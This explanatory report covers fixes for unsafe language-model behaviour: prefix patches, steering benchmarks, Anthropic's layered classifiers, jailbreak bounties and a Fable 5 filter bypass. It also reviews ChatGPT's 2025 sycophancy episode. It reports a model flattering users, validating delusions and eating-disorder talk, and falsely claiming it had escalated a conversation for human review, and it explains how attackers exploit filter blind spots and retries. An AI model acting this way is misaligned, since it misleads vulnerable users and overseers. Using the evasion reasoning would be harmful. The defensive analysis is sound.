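*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small file that a company could send to customers between major releases. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The patch adds 50 extra embeddings in front of every input. These work somewhat like a system prompt, except that training sets their numbers directly and they need not correspond to any words. For the model Llama-2-7B, the patch contains about 0.2 million numbers, or 0.003 per cent of the model's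 size. The model's weights do not change.

Training the patch requires a second, safer model to imitate, and has two stages:

1. The researchers collect the safer model's answers to a set of prompts. They then adjust the prefix P to make those answers more likely, which means maximising the sum of log p(y | P, x) over all pairs of a prompt x and a safe answer y.
2. They pair safe answers from the safer model with unsafe answers from the original one. They adjust P again so that the patched model favours the safe answer in each pair more strongly than the unpatched model does.

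The first stage alone produced fluent text that was nearly as toxic as before, and the second alone reduced toxicity but made the writing worse.

The table shows results on prompts chosen because they tend to draw out toxic text. The toxic rate is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in several attempts. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

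| Model | Toxic rate, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% → 18.3% | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% → 23.3% | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% → 1.7% | 49.4% → 44.0% |

A plain written instruction to generate safe responses left the toxic rate above 80 per cent on all three models, so most of the reduction came from the training. Aya-23 had the largest safety gain but lost more than five points in general knowledge.

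Arif and colleagues also tested 320 harmful requests on three models that they had first trained to be overly compliant. With the patch, the share of unsafe answers fell from about 70 per cent to zero. But a model that refused everything would get the same score, and the researchers did not measure how often the patched models refused harmless requests.

The method's practical advantages are clearer. The patch for Llama-2-7B takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for a replacement model, and training it takes under two hours. A company can easily withdraw the patch if it causes trouble, but customers who run the model themselves can leave it out just as easily.

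Repeated patching is a more serious problem. In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B, a patch trained only against toxicity lowered the toxic rate to 43 per cent. When the researchers trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58 per cent, even though they mixed in examples from the first task. It reached 85 per cent in a longer sequence that ended with training to refuse harmful requests. Averaging the separate toxicity and bias patches removed the protection against toxicity altogether. A company that issued a new patch for each complaint would therefore have to retest all its earlier repairs each time, as GDELT's experience also suggests.

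### Testing the neighbours of a repaired failure

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed a test for both errors of a narrow fix. They began with actual failures, because a patch has nothing to repair if the model already refuses the request. They put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models, used software to pick out and rank the unsafe answers, and checked the worst by hand. They kept 50 failures per model, 400 in all.

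For each failure, another language model writes 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, six changes to punctuation or spelling, and one version with upper and lower case swapped. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the original request's structure but ask for something innocent, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. The first score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses. The second is the share of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

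They applied the test to four methods of activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it is producing an answer, to push it towards refusing. The simplest method, AST, pushes on every prompt. The other three try to push only, or mainly, when a prompt looks harmful. These are the scores on two of the four models in the main experiment:

| Method | Qwen 3B: harmful refused | Qwen 3B: harmless not refused | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless not refused |
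|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1% | 98.6% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 95.6% | 66.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 82.5% | 82.4% | 58.5% | 76.8% |

On Gemma, AST and AdaSteer stopped almost the same share of harmful prompts, but AST refused more than 70 per cent of the harmless ones, while AdaSteer refused about 13 per cent. Testing only harmful prompts would have made the two look equally good. AlphaSteer was the best compromise on Qwen, but on Gemma it let about a third of the harmful prompts through, so a method that works on one model needs to be tested again on another.

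General ability tests do not reliably reveal this damage. On a third model, Llama 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but cut the share of harmless neighbours the model answered from 97.1 to 70.8 per cent. Arif and colleagues report stable MMLU scores for their patched Llama models, but this is therefore weak evidence that the models still answer harmless requests with the prefix added. Canesse and colleagues did not test learned prefixes, so how well such prefixes would do in their tests is unknown.

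The harmless prompts are deliberately close to harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals than these percentages suggest. The models are also small by current standards. But the test reveals a side effect that a developer might not think to look for. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer rarely refused harmless questions that reused the alarming words, but often refused harmless requests that had the same structure as the harmful one. When a developer blocks a word instead, it is fairly easy to guess which harmless text will be affected, because the block applies only to text containing that word.

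## Filters against requests for dangerous help

Blocking a word stops only the outputs that contain it, and people can phrase a request for help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack in many ways, mostly using words that students and IT staff use every day. Developers therefore trained models to refuse such requests. After release, users found they could often get the models to answer anyway, because this training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place.

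So developers put filters around the models. The filters are usually language models too, which developers train to recognise harmful content by its meaning.

### How a filter reaches a decision

A system with a filter handles a request in four steps:

1. The system sends the text to the filter. This can be more than the user's latest message. On Anthropic's current Claude models it includes files, search results and anything else the model reads, so users can trigger a block with text they did not write.
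2. The filter gives the text a score, for example between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is to be harmful.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold that the developer has chosen.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the request goes through. If it is above, the system blocks the request or hands it over to a weaker model.

Answers go through similar steps, but chatbots display an answer while still producing it, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). Each score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

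Lowering the threshold lets the filter catch more harmful text, but it also blocks more harmless text, because the filter is no better at telling the two apart. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter may then reach only the harmless material in the margin.

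### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The filter stops 95 harmful requests and lets five through. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is harmful. This happens despite the low false positive rate because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one.

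A developer therefore can't treat a single block as evidence that the user meant harm. Even if the false positive rate were ten times lower, the filter would block about 1,000 harmless requests along with 95 harmful ones. A biologist or a security engineer may be wrongly blocked every day, while most people never notice the filter.

The miss rate can also understate the risk, because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can look for accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology filter stops before the model answers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

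### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The developers use a language model to write many example requests and answers from the list, vary them by translating and rephrasing, and train the filters on the result. The filters would block too much without examples of permitted content, so these matter as much as examples of forbidden content.

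Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One apparent success was caused by a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer. Developers therefore have to test the whole system, because harmful text can reach the user even when the filter correctly flags it.

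The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained a more practical version. According to Anthropic, this version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in automated tests from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. These figures are often quoted alongside the 3,000 hours of human testing, but that testing was done on the stricter prototype. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

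The 2025 filters judged questions and answers separately, so they could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a system that considers the whole exchange and works in two stages to limit computation.

In the first stage, a probe monitors every exchange. A probe is a simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. On one open model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not cause it to flag a harmless answer.

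If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a larger filter rather than blocking it outright. It then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger filter. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger filter, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal.

| | 2025 practical version | 2026 system |
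|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of all queries |
| Universal jailbreaks reported | One, in a bounty programme | None in about 1,700 hours of testing |

The saving in computing is large and well documented, but less of the fall in refusals comes from the new design than it appears from the table. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real queries, so most of the improvement came from other changes, such as the choice of threshold.

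The evidence that the new system is harder to beat is promising but limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about 15 per cent of the time. The result also depends on who does the testing. For an intermediate version of the system, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

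### Layers and shared blind spots

Besides filtering requests, Anthropic trains the model to refuse, controls who has access, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Layers help because one can catch harmful requests that another misses. If either of two filters can block a request, each misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, and their errors are independent, only 0.25 per cent of harmful requests get past both (0.05 × 0.05).

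Now suppose that the filters share a blind spot and both always miss the same 2 per cent of harmful requests, perhaps because neither filter's training examples covered a topic. The table assumes that each filter still misses 5 per cent in total and that the two filters' errors outside the blind spot are independent.

| Number of filters | Missed if all errors are independent | Missed with a shared 2% blind spot |
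|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.003% |

Adding more filters with the same blind spot cannot bring the miss rate below 2 per cent. This is a common-mode failure, and an attacker who discovers the blind spot can make it worse by aiming every request at it.

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. With ten protections that each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all fail at once is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they always fail together. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable protection if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

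Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters for AI agents on a set of actions that included 560 a system ought to block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of these 560. Together they would have missed 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2 per cent. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4 per cent alone, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Nobody was trying to evade the filters in this test. On cases from a field the rules did not target, the rules alone missed more than half.

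The results are less encouraging when someone is attacking. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on two older open models and could not show that any pair failed independently. One filter provided most of the protection. It cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74 to 3 per cent, but let 19 per cent of another kind through. Estimates based on testing each layer separately also understated how often attacks beat the whole stack, wherever the data were precise enough to tell. The same method predicted that the stack would refuse 60 per cent of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83 per cent. The test prompts were harder than ordinary traffic, so everyday users would see far fewer refusals, but a developer who had tested only the separate layers would have underestimated both kinds of error.

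McDermid and colleagues at the University of York warn against using a model to guard a copy of itself. Text that misleads the model will probably mislead the copy too, so the second check adds little. A different model may also help less than hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which different models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, and in which models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them.

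Anthropic's system is partly open to this objection because the larger filter that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a retrained Claude model, though it is smaller than Sonnet 4.5 and not a copy of it. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores agreed with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a filter worked better than combining two filters. But the probe and the filter learned from similar data, so gaps in that data may affect both.

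A system's errors also depend on how the developer combines its filters. If either of two filters can block a request, the system misses fewer harmful requests but wrongly blocks more harmless ones. In Anthropic's two-stage system, a larger filter checks only the exchanges that a probe escalates. This reduces false positives, but the larger filter never checks harmful exchanges that the probe misses. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, which is why it escalates about 100 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

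### Claude Fable 5: updating a filter in both directions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and biology that it had deliberately set to block too much. Within two months it had tightened one and loosened the other.

Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its cybersecurity filter. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 for everyone.

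Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

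Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while researchers refined the filter. Helpful and harmful work can look very similar in biology. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the updated filter diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests.

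Diverted requests go to a weaker model, so a user whose request was flagged by mistake usually still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current arrangement, which also covers Fable 5.2. Biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. The weaker models have their own filters, so a request can be blocked twice. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer from any model.

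Retraining a filter can make it more cautious while also reducing false positives, which moving its threshold can't do. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it widened the cybersecurity safety margin because the model was better at hacking, yet the updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic still advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable models, because the filter diverts a large fraction of questions in virology, toxicology and drug design.

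### What rapid updating can promise

A developer who learns of a new bypass can collect examples of it, add them to the training data or revise the written rules, and retrain the filter. The developer then has to test the new version on both old attacks and ordinary requests. Such an update can make a known bypass nearly useless.

But the figure of more than 99 per cent for Fable 5 applies to one technique and is weak evidence about the next one. An update also cannot undo what someone obtained before the developer knew of the problem, and the method depends on somebody reporting the failure. Anthropic has opened a programme for such reports and says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind.

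Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to decide which reported bypasses are urgent. A bypass ranks higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use, and is easy to discover. If it adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it gets the lowest rank whatever its other features. The scale is sensible for setting priorities, but a developer that grades failures of its own product has an interest in rating them as less severe, so outsiders need to be able to check the ratings.

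The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build these systems, acknowledges several limits:

- Developers can keep patching a model's refusal training as people find new ways round it, but the model may then become overcautious and decline legitimate requests, such as medical questions.
- Training against known attacks can become a cat-and-mouse contest and may fail against new ones.
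- Safeguards can become less effective during use as attackers develop new methods.
- Probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model.

The Forum also cautions that test results depend on how closely the test resembles real use, including how much time, money and access the testers have. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the remaining risk by combining these results with experts' estimates of how many people might attack the system and how hard they would try. This is a better basis for a decision than a block rate alone, although the experts' estimates are necessarily uncertain.

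### Should the filter stay for good?

Developers often cannot reasonably design dangerous knowledge out of a general-purpose model, so it is legitimate to keep the knowledge and restrict its use with a guard such as a filter. The Forum points out that biological data which help a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen, and that removing all such material would make models much less useful to doctors and scientists. Models can also work out dangerous information from harmless pieces.

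A filter that runs separately from the model also stays on when a user persuades the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Anthropic made this point to SecurityWeek after a researcher claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, and said its strongest protections work this way. This is a good reason to use filters as well as trained refusals, as long as the same text does not defeat both.

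The argument against relying on filters permanently is that they leave the model's dangerous abilities intact. Anyone who gets past the filter, or steals the model's weights and runs them without it, can use all of those abilities. Nobody can prove that a trained filter will catch every dangerous request, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives a theoretical reason to expect errors. The protection also lasts only as long as the developer keeps funding tests and updates. Meanwhile, filters continue to hinder legitimate users, such as biologists whose honest work involves questions that look dangerous.

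How much it matters that some requests get past a filter depends on the harm they could cause. If the five that got through in the earlier example would each have led only to a crude phishing email, a 95 per cent block rate would be a substantial improvement on no filter. But five might be far too many if one of them could give a capable group the missing step towards a biological weapon. For hazards of that kind, it makes more sense to keep a filter permanently as one of several protections than to treat it as a reason to stop looking for a safer design.

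One such design would give most people a model that never learned the most dangerous material, and reserve the full model for verified researchers. The Forum considers such specialised models possible, but says it is unclear how well they would prevent the missing abilities from returning, and that developers would have to maintain several models. Anthropic has so far changed access and filters instead. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets verified professionals use several Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology.

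## ChatGPT, flattery and users in distress

In 2025 ChatGPT caused harm by agreeing with users, some of whom were deluded or suicidal. These users were not trying to get round any rule, so the problem was different from the one Anthropic's filters around Claude address, which is requests that the company forbids. OpenAI has since used nearly every type of fix on ChatGPT. It started with an edit to the system prompt and a rollback, and later withdrew a model that some users loved.

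### How a flattering update passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

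The problem came from post-training, in which OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

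Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If its weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither signal has changed.

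The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on malicious users. OpenAI released the new version because the users in the trial liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

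The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, partly through the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the flattery. This is a common-mode failure, since a bias in what users reward would distort both the training and the test. Before the launch, only some of the expert testers noticed anything wrong, and OpenAI overruled them.

### The Sunday-night edit and the rollback

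By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Editing a few lines of the system prompt can change a model's very next replies, because the model receives those instructions before every conversation. Copies of the prompt that users extracted suggest that OpenAI removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and added one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If so, the edit probably removed a minor cause of the flattery and discouraged flattery that had other causes.

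The edit to the model's instructions could not change its weights, which still favoured the kind of answer that training had rewarded. The new instruction had to counteract that tendency in each reply. An instruction about flattery also addresses only part of the problem, because a model can stop complimenting a user and still agree that they should act on a dangerous idea. A few lines at the start of a conversation may also have less effect after hundreds of pages of chat. OpenAI said the edit quickly reduced much of the harm, but published no measurement of the reduction.

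The rollback did replace the weights, and it was easy because OpenAI still had the old version and hardly anyone could have come to depend on the three-day-old update. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch checks and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. But a rollback can only make a product as safe as its earlier version.

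### The harm that was there before the update

The version of ChatGPT before the update already had serious problems. In March 2025, a month earlier, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble.

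Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before the update. In August his parents sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, and that nothing then interrupted the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that Adam got round its safeguards and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

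Both sides' figures could be right, because a model can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous answer another time. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first but "after many messages" give an answer that breaks its safeguards. Parts of the safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI also admitted that its filter had missed some content it should have blocked, usually because it rated the content as less serious than it was.

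The weakening probably happens because the model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, and after weeks of warm agreement, the most natural continuation is more of the same. Jared Moore, who has studied delusional spirals at Stanford University (2026), points out that chatbots also lack a way to slow such a conversation down or steer an unstable person toward help.

Longer conversations would carry more risk even if the safeguards did not weaken, because each reply adds a small risk. If each reply had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, someone who received 1,000 replies would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. The risk from repeated attempts to get past a filter adds up in the same way.

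Individual deaths do not show how often ChatGPT causes harm. At the world average of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each week, whether or not they used a chatbot. Transcripts are more informative than death counts because they show what the model contributed.

The transcripts also show different failures. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Better replies might have helped her, but the missing protection in a case like hers is another person who knows about the suicidal thoughts.

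### What Adler found in a million words

Allan Brooks's conversation took place in May 2025, after the rollback. Over nearly a month and about 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript, which is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined.

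Adler ran Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. Futurism reported that more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90 per cent affirmed that he was unique. These percentages would be more informative alongside the rates for ordinary conversations, because a classifier that flags most friendly replies would flag many of these too. Adler ran this check afterwards, so the results do not prove that anyone at OpenAI saw an alarm at the time, but they do suggest that OpenAI had tools that could have identified the conversation while it was still going on.

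When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation and marked it for human review. Adler (2025) confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT could do neither, as described in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. A false assurance like this can do further harm, because a user who believes it may not try to reach anyone else.

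Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. Its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. Adler accepts that support staff get an enormous number of messages and that many staff are not equipped to handle a crisis. But a developer that finds out about faults after release depends on reports like Brooks's, which included transcripts.

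### The measures that followed

OpenAI added most of its safeguards over the following year.

| Date | Measure | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reminders to take a break in long sessions | The user can ignore them |
| September 2025 | Routing of sensitive messages to other models | GPT-4o itself, and messages the router does not recognise |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts in some high-risk situations | Adults, and teenagers with no linked parent |
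| October 2025 | Retraining of GPT-5, by then the default model | GPT-4o, which paying users could still choose |
| January 2026 | Age prediction, which gives suspected minors a restricted version | Minors whom the software takes for adults |
| February 2026 | Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Similar behaviour in other models |
| May 2026 | Safety notes that carry over from one chat to another | Risks other than self-harm and violence |

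OpenAI could have introduced the break reminders earlier. Its researchers had worked with MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the problems, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. The researchers suggested reminders, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the idea for months. A reminder has so little downside that it hardly needed stronger evidence, although it probably doesn't achieve much, since the notices that a chatbot is not human had little effect in experiments.

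OpenAI next introduced routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system could switch a single message on a sensitive topic to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics, then switch back. This protected people who were still using GPT-4o without taking it away from them. Many objected that OpenAI was changing models without asking. Like a filter, routing also fails when its detector misses a message, and a detector can easily miss distress that builds slowly.

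The safety notes of May 2026 address that weakness. When a conversation shows signs of serious danger, a separate model writes a short factual summary that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in difficult cases spread over several chats, safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how much risk remains. An improvement of 39 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 28 per cent or from 70 to 97 per cent.

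Retraining was the measure closest to a redesign. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI write model answers, judge replies and define a good reply, and the company deployed the new version of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. Some outside evidence supports the improvement. The MIT lab from the earlier study found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

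### OpenAI's figures on distress

Later that month, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave OpenAI's first estimate of how many users showed signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so small percentages represent many people. The table adds the corresponding numbers of people to OpenAI's percentages. The last two columns compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August one.

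| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Share meeting the standard in hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 50% → 97% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. They are also uncertain, because a detector for something this rare produces many false positives. They include anyone who shows signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused it.

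Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found smaller gains than the automated tests showed. They judged that the new model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so no model could have satisfied all of them.

Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and for not committing to update the figures regularly. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, worries more generally that AI companies tend to publish the findings that make them look in control. In June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into users' safety that might produce figures the company has not published.

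### Why the test scores cannot be multiplied by the number of users

About 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the new model fell short in 9 per cent of the suicide tests. Multiplying these figures would not show how many people received a bad reply each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were especially likely to go badly. The company warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

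Suppose that out of 1,000 real conversations about suicide, 950 are fairly straightforward and the model fails in 1 per cent of them. The other 50 are as hard as those in the test, and the model fails in 9 per cent of them. The total is 14 failures, whereas applying the test's 9 per cent failure rate to all 1,000 would give 90.

The number of people affected could still be high. One person may have many conversations in a week, and the count of 1.2 million leaves out anyone whose distress the software did not detect. Outsiders would need the failure rate in a random sample of real sensitive conversations to estimate the total, but OpenAI has published only how far that rate fell. If 10 per cent of these conversations had gone wrong before the update, a 65 per cent reduction would leave 3.5 per cent, or 42,000 people a week, assuming one conversation each. An earlier rate of 1 per cent would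 leave 4,200.

The selection of cases also exaggerates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each fail on a random tenth of prompts, and a developer tests them only on the prompts that the first one failed, the first scores zero and the second scores 90 per cent. OpenAI's models didn't fail at random, and the improvement is probably real, but the jump from 27 to 92 per cent is the least reliable evidence for it. The 65 per cent fall in real use avoids this problem, although it rests on OpenAI's own unpublished method.

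These hard tests help developers compare versions of a model and find what to repair next, which they could not do with a test that every version passes.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that it switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. It is not a separate model. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts shortly before the launch and repeated the prompts afterwards. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

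Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but parental alerts mostly failed. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no parent received an alert. If OpenAI's system sent alerts for one in five such accounts, the chance of no alerts across 13 accounts would be about 5 per cent. Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that they depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

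Waiting for a pattern before alerting parents would reduce false alarms, which can expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent who reacts badly. But it works poorly when a teenager mentions suicide for the first time. Parents who expect to be alerted to a crisis may also watch less closely, so an unreliable alert could be worse than none for some families. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described the failures alongside OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use its products.

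ChatGPT also omitted more than a quarter of the referrals to crisis help that the testers considered necessary. This is compatible with OpenAI's scores of over 90 per cent, because one of its main measures checks that a reply contains nothing forbidden, and a kind, harmless reply can pass without mentioning a helpline. The institute also chose its prompts, so the result does not show how often teenagers in crisis get no referral.

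Age prediction performed worst. Testers who had registered as adults were never moved to the teenage version, even after many days and after telling ChatGPT that they were 13, which it acknowledged. None of the protections for teenagers applied to those accounts.

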